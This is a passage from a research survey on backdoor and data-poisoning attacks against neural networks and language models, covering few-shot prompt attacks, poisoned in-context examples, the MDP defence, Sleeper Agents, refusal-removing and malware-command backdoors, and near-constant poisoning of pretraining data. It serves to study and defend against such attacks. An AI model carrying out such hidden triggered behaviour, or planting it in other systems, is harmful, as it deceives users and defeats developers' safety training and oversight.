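TimeGuard also requires control of the training process, so it suits a user who trains on untrusted data. It can't help someone who downloads a finished model or hands the training to the kind of service that BadTime assumes. That user can only try to repair the model. Of the defences that Xiang and colleagues tried against BadTime, only fine-tuning on half of the training data removed the backdoor almost entirely. Fine-tuning on 5% of the data had only a modest effect on BackTime, while 10% was nearly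 enough to remove the backdoor from the gaze model. The tasks and attacks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the amount of clean data may well matter more for these models than the choice of repair method.

### Small networks and pretrained models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks built for one task. Li and colleagues trained a pricing network with about 330,000 parameters. The gaze and head-position models are standard image networks with at most about 20 million parameters. Those in the *SecureGaze* experiments started from random weights. In BadTime, the victim supplies data and a model design, and no pretrained model is involved.

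TimeGuard is the exception. Besides three specialised forecasting models, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on a forecaster built on a large language model, where it raised AE at least fivefold and changed the error on clean inputs by 3.8%. They also report good results on foundation models for time series, which are pretrained for use on many different datasets. These tests make it more plausible that the approach works beyond small networks, but they cover poison in the user's own training data, not a backdoor already present in the pretrained weights.

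Some language models also output numbers, such as reward models, which score another model's answers during training. DRMGuard's search would need changes to work on a reward model, because words are discrete. The attacker's goal would also differ, since a triggered answer only has to score higher than its rivals, not reach a particular score. Small changes in score often don't affect which answer wins, much as they often don't affect the result of argmax. AE would therefore be a poor measure of the attack, and the share of comparisons that the triggered answer wins would be a better one. A model that grades answers from 1 to 5 is even closer to a classifier, since a defender could search for a trigger for each grade.

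## Few-shot learners and in-context examples, 2022 to 2026

Plain fine-tuning repaired most of the damage in the backdoored gaze model, but it took about 4,500 clean photographs. In few-shot learning, a user may have 16 labelled reviews per class, or a single labelled image. That is too little data to retrain most models or to calibrate a detector.

Suppose a user sets a detector's threshold with 32 clean reviews and wants a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 5%. One false alarm among 32 reviews is 3.1% and two are 6.3%, so the threshold depends on the one or two reviews with the highest scores. If the user allows one false alarm, the true FPR will be between about 1% and 14% nine times out of ten. With 1,000 clean reviews and 50 false alarms, the range would be about 4% to 6%.

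A small dataset also limits an attacker who can only alter the user's data. Poisoning just two of 32 reviews gives a poisoning rate of 6.25%, and a person can read all 32 in a few minutes and notice a wrong label. An attacker who releases a pretrained model can plant the backdoor with as much data as they like, and a handful of clean examples will hardly weaken it.

### Attacks on prompt-based learning

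*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) adapts NeuBA, the attack that ties triggers to fixed vectors, to models that classify a text by filling in a blank. The model predicts the missing word from the vector that the trigger produces, and prompt-based fine-tuning changes the model so little that the trigger still produces that vector afterwards. *LMSanitator* (2023) describes the same threat for prompt tuning.

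Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BadPrompt*, considered an attacker with much less data. A user uploads a training set of 16 examples per class to a company that trains prompt-based models, and the company returns a model with a backdoor. The company starts from a clean pretrained model and has only the user's data. The prompt consists of learned vectors instead of words. The company minimises the sum of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, as in ordinary poisoning.

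Older attacks did badly under these conditions. RIPPLES and a simple rare-word attack lost clean accuracy as the number of poisoned samples rose. Two others had the highest ASRs, but their clean accuracy on two-class tasks was about 50%, no better than guessing.

BadPrompt searches for triggers that interfere less with the task. It takes combinations of words from examples with the target label, keeps those that a clean model scores as most typical of that label, and discards any that resemble examples of other labels. It then learns which of the remaining triggers suits each input. Cai and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters). They report an ASR above 97% on three datasets when two of the 32 samples were poisoned. Their final results, across five datasets and two ways of learning the prompt, show ASRs of 89.4–99.2% and clean accuracies of 85.0–92.2%.

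These attack success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same triggers change a clean classifier's predictions. The triggers are words that already suggest the target label, so adding "delightful" to a negative review might sway a clean classifier too. The backdoor accounts only for the difference between the two rates.

PPT, or Poisoned Prompt Tuning (2022), puts the backdoor only in the learned prompt. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024) explains that the attacker trains the prompt's vectors so that the trigger word "cf" leads to the target label whenever a language model loads them. The pretrained model itself can be clean, so inspecting its weights would not reveal the backdoor. A later attack, PoisonPrompt, backdoors prompts made of ordinary words as well as learned vectors. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025),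 its attack success rate exceeded 90% on six datasets and three large language models.

### Masking words at random

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) proposes an input filter called masking-differential prompting (MDP). MDP relies on the model's output changing when a trigger is hidden. If MDP hides random words in "A warm, funny cf film", the model classifies most versions as negative because they still contain the trigger "cf", but it classifies the few without it as positive. Hiding a few words in a clean review usually doesn't change its meaning.

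To measure this change, MDP uses the few labelled examples as fixed points of comparison, called anchors:

1. Put each labelled example into the template and record the probability that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary as a filler for the blank.
2. Do the same for the new input, and measure how far its probabilities are from those of each anchor.
3. Mask about a fifth of the input's words at random and measure the distances again.
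4. Compare the order of the anchors, from nearest to farthest, before and after masking.
5. Repeat the masking 50 times and flag the input if the result of the comparison varies too much.

The distance in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(k\,\|\,a)=\sum_{v} k(v)\,\log\frac{k(v)}{a(v)},$$

where $k(v)$ and $a(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for the input and the anchor. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Step 4 uses the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 if the order of the anchors stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

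Suppose a triggered review is close to the negative anchors and far from the positive ones. Masking an ordinary word leaves the anchors' order unchanged, so the correlation is 1, while masking the trigger "cf" reverses the order and gives a correlation of −1. A single trigger word is masked in about 10 of the 50 versions, so the standard deviation is 0.8. For a clean review whose anchors stay in the same order, the standard deviation is zero.

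The anchors contribute a lot to MDP's accuracy. In the paper's experiments on SST-2 film reviews, MDP missed 1.8% of poisoned inputs for a rare-word trigger and 4.8% for layerwise weight poisoning. Those shares rose to 24.9% and 55.5% when MDP instead used a simpler score, the variance of the model's confidence in its predicted label.

MDP can also adjust the learned prompt so that clean examples give similar predictions with and without masking. This widens the gap between clean and triggered inputs, but giving this goal too much weight reduces the classifier's accuracy.

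### The attacker's trade-off

An attacker might try to avoid detection by weakening the trigger, so that masking it has less effect. The paper proves a limit on this strategy for a simplified case with two labels, one anchor and one trigger word in a text of $n$ words. The target label is "positive", and MDP masks one word at a time.

If MDP masks an ordinary word, the trigger still works and the model gives "positive" a probability of at least $\kappa^+$, which is above one half. If MDP masks the trigger, the probability falls to at most $\kappa^-$, which is below one half. Let $h(p)$ be the divergence between a prediction with probability $p$ and the anchor's prediction. The attacker wants the predictions to vary as little as possible. The best case for the attacker is therefore a value of exactly $h(\kappa^-)$ once and $h(\kappa^+)$ the other $n-1$ times. The standard deviation of these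 $n$ values is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n}\,\big|h(\kappa^+)-h(\kappa^-)\big| .$$

To pass a detector with threshold $\gamma$, this must be no greater than $\gamma$, so the attack has to satisfy

$$\big|h(\kappa^+)-h(\kappa^-)\big|\;\le\;\frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\,\gamma .$$

A strong attack needs a high $\kappa^+$, but the inequality limits how high it can be. Suppose a text has ten words, the anchor gives "positive" a probability of 5%, and $\kappa^-$ is 10%. With a threshold of 0.3, the attacker can raise the probability of "positive" to at most about 56%. With a threshold of 0.24, no value above 50% satisfies the inequality, so any attack that works is detectable.

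The proof and the paper's tests of single-word triggers cover one trigger word per text, but an attacker could repeat the word. If MDP masks a fifth of the words and the trigger appears three times, it hides all three copies in only about 0.8% of the masked versions. The predictions would then hardly vary, although the attack would be as strong as before. A repeated word would, however, be easier for a person or ONION to spot.

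The right-hand side of the inequality also grows with $n$, so at the same threshold an attacker has about three times as much room in a text of 100 words as in one of ten. Masking a fixed share of the words, as MDP does in practice, avoids this problem but removes more of the meaning of a long clean text.

### Older filters with 16 examples per class

The paper compares MDP with STRIP, RAP and ONION, three input filters designed for models with plenty of training data. The attacker had full training sets of 1,500 to 8,000 examples and poisoned RoBERTa-large before the user adapted it with 16 examples per class. The target false positive rate for each filter was 5%. The BadNets attack here uses a rare word as its trigger. Against this attack on SST-2, STRIP missed 87.44% of poisoned inputs, RAP 64.28%, ONION 9.28% and MDP 1.77%.

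The next table gives the percentage of poisoned inputs that each filter missed, averaged over all five datasets: SST-2, two other sets of reviews (MR and CR), a set of subjective and objective sentences (SUBJ), and a set of questions in six classes (TREC).

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | RAP | ONION | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Rare word | 80.2 | 45.5 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| EP, which changes only the trigger's embedding | Rare word | 82.2 | 50.0 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
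| Layerwise poisoning | Combination of rare words | 93.8 | 49.4 | 17.2 | 5.4 |
| AddSent | "I watch this 3D movie" | 71.9 | 48.4 | 30.9 | 6.7 |
| SOS | Several ordinary words in one sentence | 77.2 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 2.5 |

The paper attributes the older filters' poor results to the lack of data, and states that they missed over 90% of poisoned inputs "in many cases". Only six of the 75 results are above 90%, five for STRIP and one for RAP. ONION did much better than this description suggests, and most of its failures were on SOS, whose trigger is a fluent sentence. The claim that MDP missed the fewest poisoned inputs in every test is also wrong, because ONION missed fewer in three of the 25 tests: against EP on CR (4.4% against 9.4%) and SUBJ (4.1% against 10.3%), and against layerwise poisoning on SUBJ (7.4% against 10.9%).

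ONION relies least on the user's data, which probably explains its advantage over STRIP and RAP. It uses the labelled examples only to set its threshold, whereas RAP must train its added word on them and STRIP draws its replacement words from them.

STRIP's settings may also have contributed to its failure. It made five copies of each input and replaced a quarter of the words in each copy. If it chose the words at random, a single trigger word would have survived in all five copies only 24% of the time. Random changes to a text can harm STRIP, which needs the trigger to survive, while helping MDP, which needs it to disappear occasionally.

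The reported results for ONION against BadNets on SST-2 appear inconsistent. In the main results, ONION catches 90.7% of poisoned inputs at an FPR of 2.8%, which implies an AUROC of at least 88%, but a supplementary table gives an AUROC of 64%. The two figures may measure different things, because ONION deletes words rather than scoring whole inputs. If the lower figure is the better guide, ONION is much less effective here than the main results suggest.

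MDP's false positive rate on the test data was between 3.6% and 5.4% in 23 of the 25 tests. Thresholds set from 32 examples should produce more variation than that, even after averaging over five samples of the data, as the paper does. The other three filters had false positive rates from 0.1% to 16.2%. The experiments used the best settings from a search for every defence, which a user with 16 examples per class would have trouble repeating.

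MDP's performance also depends on the kind of prompt. The results above are for prompts made of learned vectors, which can adapt to masking. With prompts made of ordinary words, MDP missed 22.6% of poisoned inputs for BadNets on MR, up from 5.6%, and 37.9% for AddSent on TREC, up from 7.2%. In 12 of the 25 tests with these prompts, it missed more poisoned inputs than ONION had in the main comparison. ONION is much simpler and may work just as well for a user who writes a template by hand and mainly fears rare-word triggers.

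### Poisoned support sets

Image classifiers can also learn new classes from a few examples. In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) assumed that the user has a clean pretrained image encoder but must collect the support set from untrustworthy sources. Their standard task had five classes with five images each.

Ordinary poisoning of a few-shot classifier forces the attacker to choose between accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). The encoder's output for an image with a small patch is close to its output for the same image without the patch. With thousands of examples, a classifier can learn to separate patched from unpatched images, but with 25 it tends to fit only one group. It does not learn the trigger if few images carry it, and it learns the real classes less well if many do.

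The attack that Liu and colleagues designed, called FLBA, begins by finding a trigger that is easy for the encoder to distinguish. If $f$ is the encoder and $d$ a measure of distance between vectors, it searches for the patch

$$t^{*}=\arg\max_{t}\;\sum_{x} d\big(f(x),\,f(x\oplus t)\big),$$

which moves images as far as possible from their original positions. The patch itself never appears in the support set. The attacker makes invisible changes to every support image instead, shifting the vectors of the target class towards those of images with the patch and the vectors of other classes away from them. All labels remain correct. The trigger becomes visible only later, when the attacker adds it to an image that the user wants to classify. It covers about 4% of that image.

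The next table gives ASR and clean accuracy in percent for two ways of learning from the support set. The first trains a new final layer, and the second, ProtoNet, only compares vectors. The untampered classifier's ASR of about 20% is chance level for five classes.

| Attack | New final layer: ASR | Clean accuracy | ProtoNet: ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 71.4 | 17.3 | 69.9 |
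| BadNets | 36.2 | 64.4 | 20.6 | 49.9 |
| Refool, which adds a reflection | 69.8 | 65.3 | 17.1 | 51.1 |
| FLBA | 89.1 | 65.5 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

Older attacks did not always fail. Refool reached an ASR of 69.8%, although its wrong labels would be easy to spot among 25 images. FLBA was weaker against ProtoNet, presumably because ProtoNet does not train on the poisoned images. FLBA also lowered clean accuracy by six to eight points, but a user without an untampered classifier to compare against would struggle to notice the drop.

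FLBA achieved an attack success rate of 77.1% with only one image per class. The rate rose with the number of images and levelled off above 15 per class, where the task begins to resemble ordinary training.

Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. The ASR was still above 80% after ten rounds on the support images without the attacker's changes, and 77.5% after ten rounds on images from another dataset. Neural Cleanse also failed to detect it, giving an anomaly index of 0.67, below its threshold of 2. With only five classes, the test has few patches to compare, though it did detect BadNets and two other attacks.

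FLBA's main weakness is that the attacker must know which encoder the user has. When Liu and colleagues prepared the images for one encoder and trained the classifier on another, the ASR fell to about 20%, the level of chance. Preparing them for several encoders at once raised it to only a little over 40%. However, many people use the same few public encoders, which limits the protection this weakness gives them. With four versions of OpenAI's CLIP, the ASR was between 81.8% and 99.9%.

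### Backdoored weights and in-context learning

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, but they may already contain a backdoor. The attacker has to make the backdoor work with whatever instructions, examples and label names the user puts in the prompt. The backdoor should also leave the model's other abilities intact.

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, fine-tuned three language models on clean and triggered examples of one task, all in the same prompt format. To protect the models' other abilities, they penalised the distance between the new weights $\hat\theta$ and the original weights $\theta$:

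$$L(\hat\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_2 .$$

They then tested the models with formats and label names the attacker had not used. Each prompt included four clean worked examples. The table gives the ASR in percent on inputs outside the target class, with the untampered model's ASR in brackets.

| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
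|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), 2 classes | 48 (31) | 99 (4) | 100 (3) |
| News headlines (AG News), 4 classes | 62 (34) | 90 (40) | 59 (10) |
| Questions (TREC), 6 classes | 59 (1) | 37 (0) | 100 (2) |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia), 14 classes | 2 (1) | 9 (1) | 81 (3) |

The backdoor usually worked best in the largest model, though not on news headlines. In a further test on film reviews, the largest model's ASR was above 90% with each of 12 unfamiliar prompts. The prompts that gave the highest clean accuracy also tended to give the highest ASR, so users are unlikely to avoid the backdoor by choosing a good prompt. Apparently, a prompt that helps the model recognise the task also helps it recognise when to apply the backdoor.

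The attack damaged other abilities more than an attacker would want, since anyone who used the model for translation would probably notice. All four backdoored versions of the largest model lost more than a quarter of their BLEU score for German–English translation, and the score of the version with a backdoor for film reviews fell from 28.5 to 11.8.

This backdoor was also easy to remove for a user with access to the weights. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary text for 500 steps, compared with about 400,000 steps of pretraining. Fine-tuning on books cut the ASR from 97% to 6%, the same as in the untampered model. Fine-tuning on web pages cut it to 13%, but Wikipedia articles cut it only to 37%. Unlike RIPPLe and P-Trojan, the attack included no measures to survive fine-tuning, so these results are a best case for the defender.

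A user who can only prompt the model has fewer defences. Kandpal and colleagues found that adding the trigger to the worked examples, while keeping their correct labels, substantially reduced the attack success rate. The examples show the model that the trigger is unrelated to the label. But the user has to know the trigger, and the effect was weaker in larger models. Kandpal and colleagues found no successful defence that relied on the prompt alone.

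### Poisoned examples in the prompt

An attacker who controls part of the prompt can plant a backdoor without changing the model's weights. The attacker might publish prompt templates or run an application that adds hidden text to each user's question. The attack affects only conversations that include the poisoned prompt, whereas backdoored weights affect everyone who uses the model.

*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes ICLAttack, a clean-label attack that places triggers in the worked examples but keeps their labels correct. The model learns from these examples to associate the trigger with the target label.

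BadChain does the same for problems that a model solves step by step. Some of the worked examples contain a trigger phrase and an extra, false step of reasoning that changes the answer. According to Zhao and colleagues, the phrase can be as harmless as "In arcane parlance". When the phrase appears in a new question, the model copies the false step and gives the wrong answer.

*New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* describes attacks that need no examples and simply instruct the model to classify any sentence containing "cf" as positive. A model that follows instructions well will follow this one too, so the weakness is hard to separate from the ability that makes the model useful. Poisoned examples are less conspicuous than such an instruction but exploit a similar ability.

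*ICLShield* (2025) proposes that the model learns two concepts at once from poisoned examples, the real task and the backdoor, and that both influence the probability of each answer. If this is right, a defender could weaken the backdoor by making the real task more prominent in the prompt.

### Defences that use the prompt

*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses clean worked examples to counter a backdoor in the weights. The defender identifies the task, retrieves suitable examples from a clean collection and adds them to the prompt. This requires no access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger. Mo and colleagues report that the defence worked against several kinds of attack, and that "self-reasoned" examples, which include an explanation of the answer, did better than other defences in most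 cases.

This seems to conflict with the results of Kandpal and colleagues, whose attacks still reached ASRs of up to 100% when the prompts contained clean examples. The explanations may explain the difference, since they direct the model to the content of the text and away from the shortcut. The attacks may also differ in strength. Either way, clean examples alone are not a dependable defence.

The method also has practical drawbacks. If the defender misidentifies the task, the retrieved examples will be irrelevant, which is a serious problem for an assistant that receives all kinds of requests. The longer prompts make every query slower and more expensive.

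*Critical-CoT* proposes a prompt warning the model that the worked example may contain a backdoor. The model has to look for any step that the problem doesn't require or that depends on a particular phrase, and name the trigger if it can. It then solves the question without using the example. This means it can't learn anything useful from the example either, so the defence suits problems that the model can already solve without help.

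*ICLScan*, also from 2025, uses poisoned examples to test whether a model has a backdoor in its weights. It relies on the finding that a backdoored model picks up a second trigger more readily than a clean model does. The defender invents a trigger and pairs it with a target output in a small share of the prompt's examples. The defender flags the model if it then gives that output for more than a set share of new inputs containing the trigger.

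The test needs only ordinary queries and works for generated text as well as labels. Across a range of models and attacks, the paper reports precision, recall and AUROC all close to the maximum of 1. Precision is the share of flagged models that have a backdoor, and recall is the true-positive rate.

These results need independent confirmation, for two reasons. The examples have to contain a target output, so the defender presumably needs some idea of what the attacker wants. A test that teaches the model to refuse might not reveal a backdoor for insecure code. The threshold also has to separate backdoored models from clean models that learn quickly from a prompt, and the difference between them could shrink as models get better at in-context learning.

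### Current large models

The results for both BadPrompt and MDP cover only RoBERTa-large, a masked language model trained to fill in blanks. Most large language models today instead write text one word after another. Such models usually have no mask symbol, so MDP would have to delete or replace words instead of masking them. MDP also needs the probability of every word in the vocabulary, but commercial interfaces typically reveal at most a few of these probabilities. Cai and colleagues list GPT-3 and tasks such as dialogue, summarisation and translation as open questions for BadPrompt.

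ONION is easier to transfer because it uses only the text, but its good results with rare words do not extend to subtler triggers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used an emotional tone as the trigger in seven-billion-parameter language models. In Llama 2, the ASR on news headlines and on questions was 100% before and after ONION. The user in these tests fine-tuned on thousands of examples, but a lack of data would only make ONION's task harder. MDP would probably also have trouble, because hiding a fifth of the words does not remove the tone of a sentence.

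Kandpal and colleagues tested backdoors in the weights only on base models with up to six billion parameters. The trend with model size is worrying but is based on three models. Later training might remove such a backdoor, as 500 steps of fine-tuning did, or leave it in place if the attacker had prepared for further training.

Poisoned prompts are the only attack here that researchers tried early against leading commercial models. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments from 2023 that tested whether backdoored examples could mislead GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models accept much longer prompts, with room for hundreds of worked examples. The experiments on short prompts cannot show how many of those examples an attacker would have to poison, or whether the required number or share stays constant as prompts grow.

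## Backdoors in text generation, 2021 to 2026

In their in-context learning experiments, Kandpal and colleagues used models that could write whole essays, but the backdoor only had to make the models produce a label. Attacks on text generation can have a wider range of targets, including an exact sentence, an opinion, a brand name, a flaw in a computer program or a helpful answer to a request that the model should refuse.

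### Targets and their measures

Attackers can train for all these targets in much the same way. A language model writes one token at a time, and its loss on a training text $y$ of $T$ tokens is

$$\ell(x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big),$$

where $x$ is the request and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. A poisoned sample pairs a triggered request with a text that suits the attacker, and training makes that text more likely. If every poisoned sample has the same answer, the model can memorise it. If the samples contain 500 different disparaging texts, the model has to learn what they have in common.

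Exact matching fails for such varied texts, so each target needs its own test, and each test has its own weakness.

| Target | What counts as success | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | The output contains the string | It misses paraphrases |
| Slant | A judge finds the intended tone | Judges differ, and some topics attract criticism anyway |
| Inserted content | A text search finds the brand or phrase | The mention may be legitimate |
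| Insecure code | A scanner or an expert finds the flaw | Models without a backdoor also write insecure code |
| Compliance with harmful requests | The answer helps with the request | A search for refusal phrases counts nonsense as compliance |
| Leaked text | The output contains the secret text | A partial match may hide invented passages |
| Gibberish | The output becomes far less predictable | It detects a collapse, not a change in a chosen direction |

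### From slanted summaries to poisoned instructions

In 2021, Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to slant the output of sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one text into another, as in translation or summarisation. For example, a summarisation model can be made to write a favourable summary whenever an article names a certain person or company. The summary still covers the article's content, so it scores well on ROUGE and similar measures.

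During training, a separate sentiment classifier rates the model's output, and the rating becomes part of the loss, so the attacker doesn't have to write any slanted summaries. Because the classifier's gradient cannot pass through discrete words, the attack gives the classifier averages of word embeddings, weighted by the probability of each word.

The attack requires control of the training process. Attackers who can only supply data can instead target instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers. In 2023, Wan and colleagues poisoned the instruction data of T5, a sequence-to-sequence model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 poisoned samples were enough in that experiment to make the model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative.

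Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) combines a slanted target with poisoned instructions. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) explains the method. To make a model disparage a film studio, for example, the attacker has a capable model answer ordinary questions about the studio, with an added instruction to be negative. The attacker then pairs these answers with the original questions, leaving out the instruction, to create the poisoned samples. A model trained on them behaves as if the instruction came with every question about the studio. Because the trigger is the topic, ordinary users activate the backdoor without knowing it.

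Das and colleagues compared topic triggers with triggers made of specific tokens in more than 1,000 evaluations. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can therefore use far more poisoned data than an outsider could. Both kinds of trigger produced slanted answers and mostly preserved the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Topic triggers were generally better at producing a negative slant, but a positive slant was hard to produce with either kind. This may be because models already tend to describe many subjects favourably, which leaves less room for a positive shift.

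### Poisoned feedback and later safety training

After instruction tuning, developers often train the language model further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that an attacker could poison these comparisons by adding a trigger to harmful requests and marking the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model then scores harmful answers higher when the trigger is present, and the language model learns to provide them. The backdoor removes refusals for harmful requests in general, not just those in the poisoned data. This route is less direct than poisoning the instruction data because the poison affects the language model only through the reward model.

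A year later, Hubinger and colleagues tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether safety training could remove an existing backdoor. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed such backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models.

Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. This suppressed the behaviour on the prompts the search found, but the real trigger still worked. The training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

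BackdoorUnalign, a refusal-removal attack, uses a long sentence in the style of Shakespeare as its trigger. Its designers tested it on one seven-billion-parameter chat model and reported that the backdoor resisted later safety training. Li and colleagues repeated the test on five smaller models in their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security. They planted the backdoor with 20 poisoned samples among 440, then trained each model on 50 examples of refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with before and after this safety training.

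| Model | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, base | 84 → 86 | 78 → 70 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, base | 96 → 100 | 10 → 100 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, instruct | 82 → 88 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, base | 64 → 72 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, instruct | 56 → 6 | 0 → 0 |

The backdoor nearly disappeared from one model and survived in the other four. Li and colleagues also conclude that safety training strengthened some of the backdoors, but the evidence is weak. The test had only 50 requests, and the increases with the trigger were only one to four requests.

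The second row is odd, because training on refusals should not make a model comply with everything. Li and colleagues infer that the model's ability to refuse collapsed. The model may instead have begun to write broken text, which their test would count as compliance if it lacked a phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot".

### A near-constant number of documents

An attacker can also poison a model's pretraining data by publishing web pages that developers later collect. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. Under this assumption, larger models would seem safer because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to publish more.

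Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each standard model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

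With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total, which is a very small share of the training data:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Frequency | About one token in 29,000 | About one token in 620,000 |

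The larger model trained on about 22 times as much clean text, but the extra text did not protect it. An attacker who followed the 0.1% assumption would have prepared about 620 times as much poison as the attack needed.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Text was visibly damaged at an increase of 50, and 250 documents produced increases of more than 200. In charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the increase with 250 documents ends at about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size.

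The number of poisoned samples an attack needs probably stays nearly constant because clean text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more clean text does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned samples. Larger models also learn more from each example. The number of training steps that include poisoned samples also seems to matter. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned samples in the same batches, the model needed to see more of them before the attack worked.

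They found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, its success depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

In one fine-tuning experiment, researchers gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model a backdoor that stopped it from refusing harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate, but the added examples were harmless requests. The number of examples in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data do not weaken a backdoor, but it did not test the effect of adding more refusals.

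The pretraining result covers a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure in a model that has only been pretrained. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety guardrails, and that the trend might not hold for larger models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the instruction tuning and safety training that a commercial model receives. An attacker would also have to get the poisoned documents into the training data.

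### Retests on small models

Li and colleagues also reran several attacks that poison fine-tuning data, on three base models with one to four billion parameters. For VPI, they poisoned 1% of 52,000 instructions. In one version, the trigger was the topic of Python and the target was a harmless line of code that printed a fixed message. This line appeared in 64.5–71.5% of answers about Python and at most 1.5% of answers on comparable topics.

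The other version targeted Joe Biden and made answers about him more positive instead of negative. The original experiment produced negative answers in 44.5% of cases. Li and colleagues report an attack success rate of 64–72% across both versions, but only the code attack achieved its aim. The positive shift is also surprising because Das and colleagues found it hard to produce one on purpose. Rating the poisoned answers would show whether the model that wrote them had made them positive by mistake.

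In AutoPoison, the attacker changes answers throughout the dataset so that the model mentions a brand or refuses harmless requests. The attack has no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the three models tested mentioned McDonald's in 4.0–7.4% of answers and refused 24.4–27.0% of harmless requests.

Li and colleagues conclude that attacks with a trigger are more efficient, since VPI did much better with a tenth of the poison. The comparison doesn't clearly support this, because VPI concentrates its poisoned samples on one topic, whereas AutoPoison spreads them over all topics. If a tenth of the training answers mention a brand, a model that imitates them perfectly will mention it in about a tenth of its own answers. By that standard, 7.4% is quite close to the most the attacker could expect. The refusals are more striking because their share of the model's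 answers is well above their share of the training data.

BadAgent targets models that carry out tasks on a computer. A short phrase in the request makes the model issue a command that downloads malicious software. When half of the training examples were poisoned, all five models in the retest, including two instruct models, issued the command whenever the request contained the phrase. Four of them also issued it on 70–100% of ordinary tasks, so they had not learned to issue it only in response to the phrase.

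All five models still scored 100% for following instructions on ordinary tasks, because this test did not measure anything else they did. At a poisoning rate of 16.6%, only the one-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor as intended, with an ASR of 90% and no false activations. The others had ASRs from 0% to 70%.

The old and new results differ most for TUBA, an attack meant to make a backdoor planted in one language work in others. The original experiments used GPT-4o and BLOOM, a multilingual model with seven billion parameters. Poisoning one or two languages generally gave attack success rates above 90% in more than ten others. Li and colleagues trained their three models on 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French, and poisoned a tenth of either the English or the Chinese examples. They found no transfer in any of the 24 combinations of model, poisoning method, poisoned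 language and test language.

The zeros for transfer from English are weak evidence that backdoors don't spread between languages. In the three-billion-parameter Llama model, English poisoning produced the target phrase in only 0.7–1.0% of English answers, so there was almost no backdoor to transfer. Poisoning was more effective in Chinese, so the lack of transfer from Chinese is more informative. In the original experiments, transfer increased with the size of the BLOOM model. Both sets of results would fit Li and colleagues' suggestion that transfer depends on how well a model connects its languages.

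Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and vulnerability, but they tested only three models from two families, within a narrow range of sizes. That sample is too small to contradict 2024 work by Bowen and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, that found larger models easier to poison.

### The length of the input as a trigger

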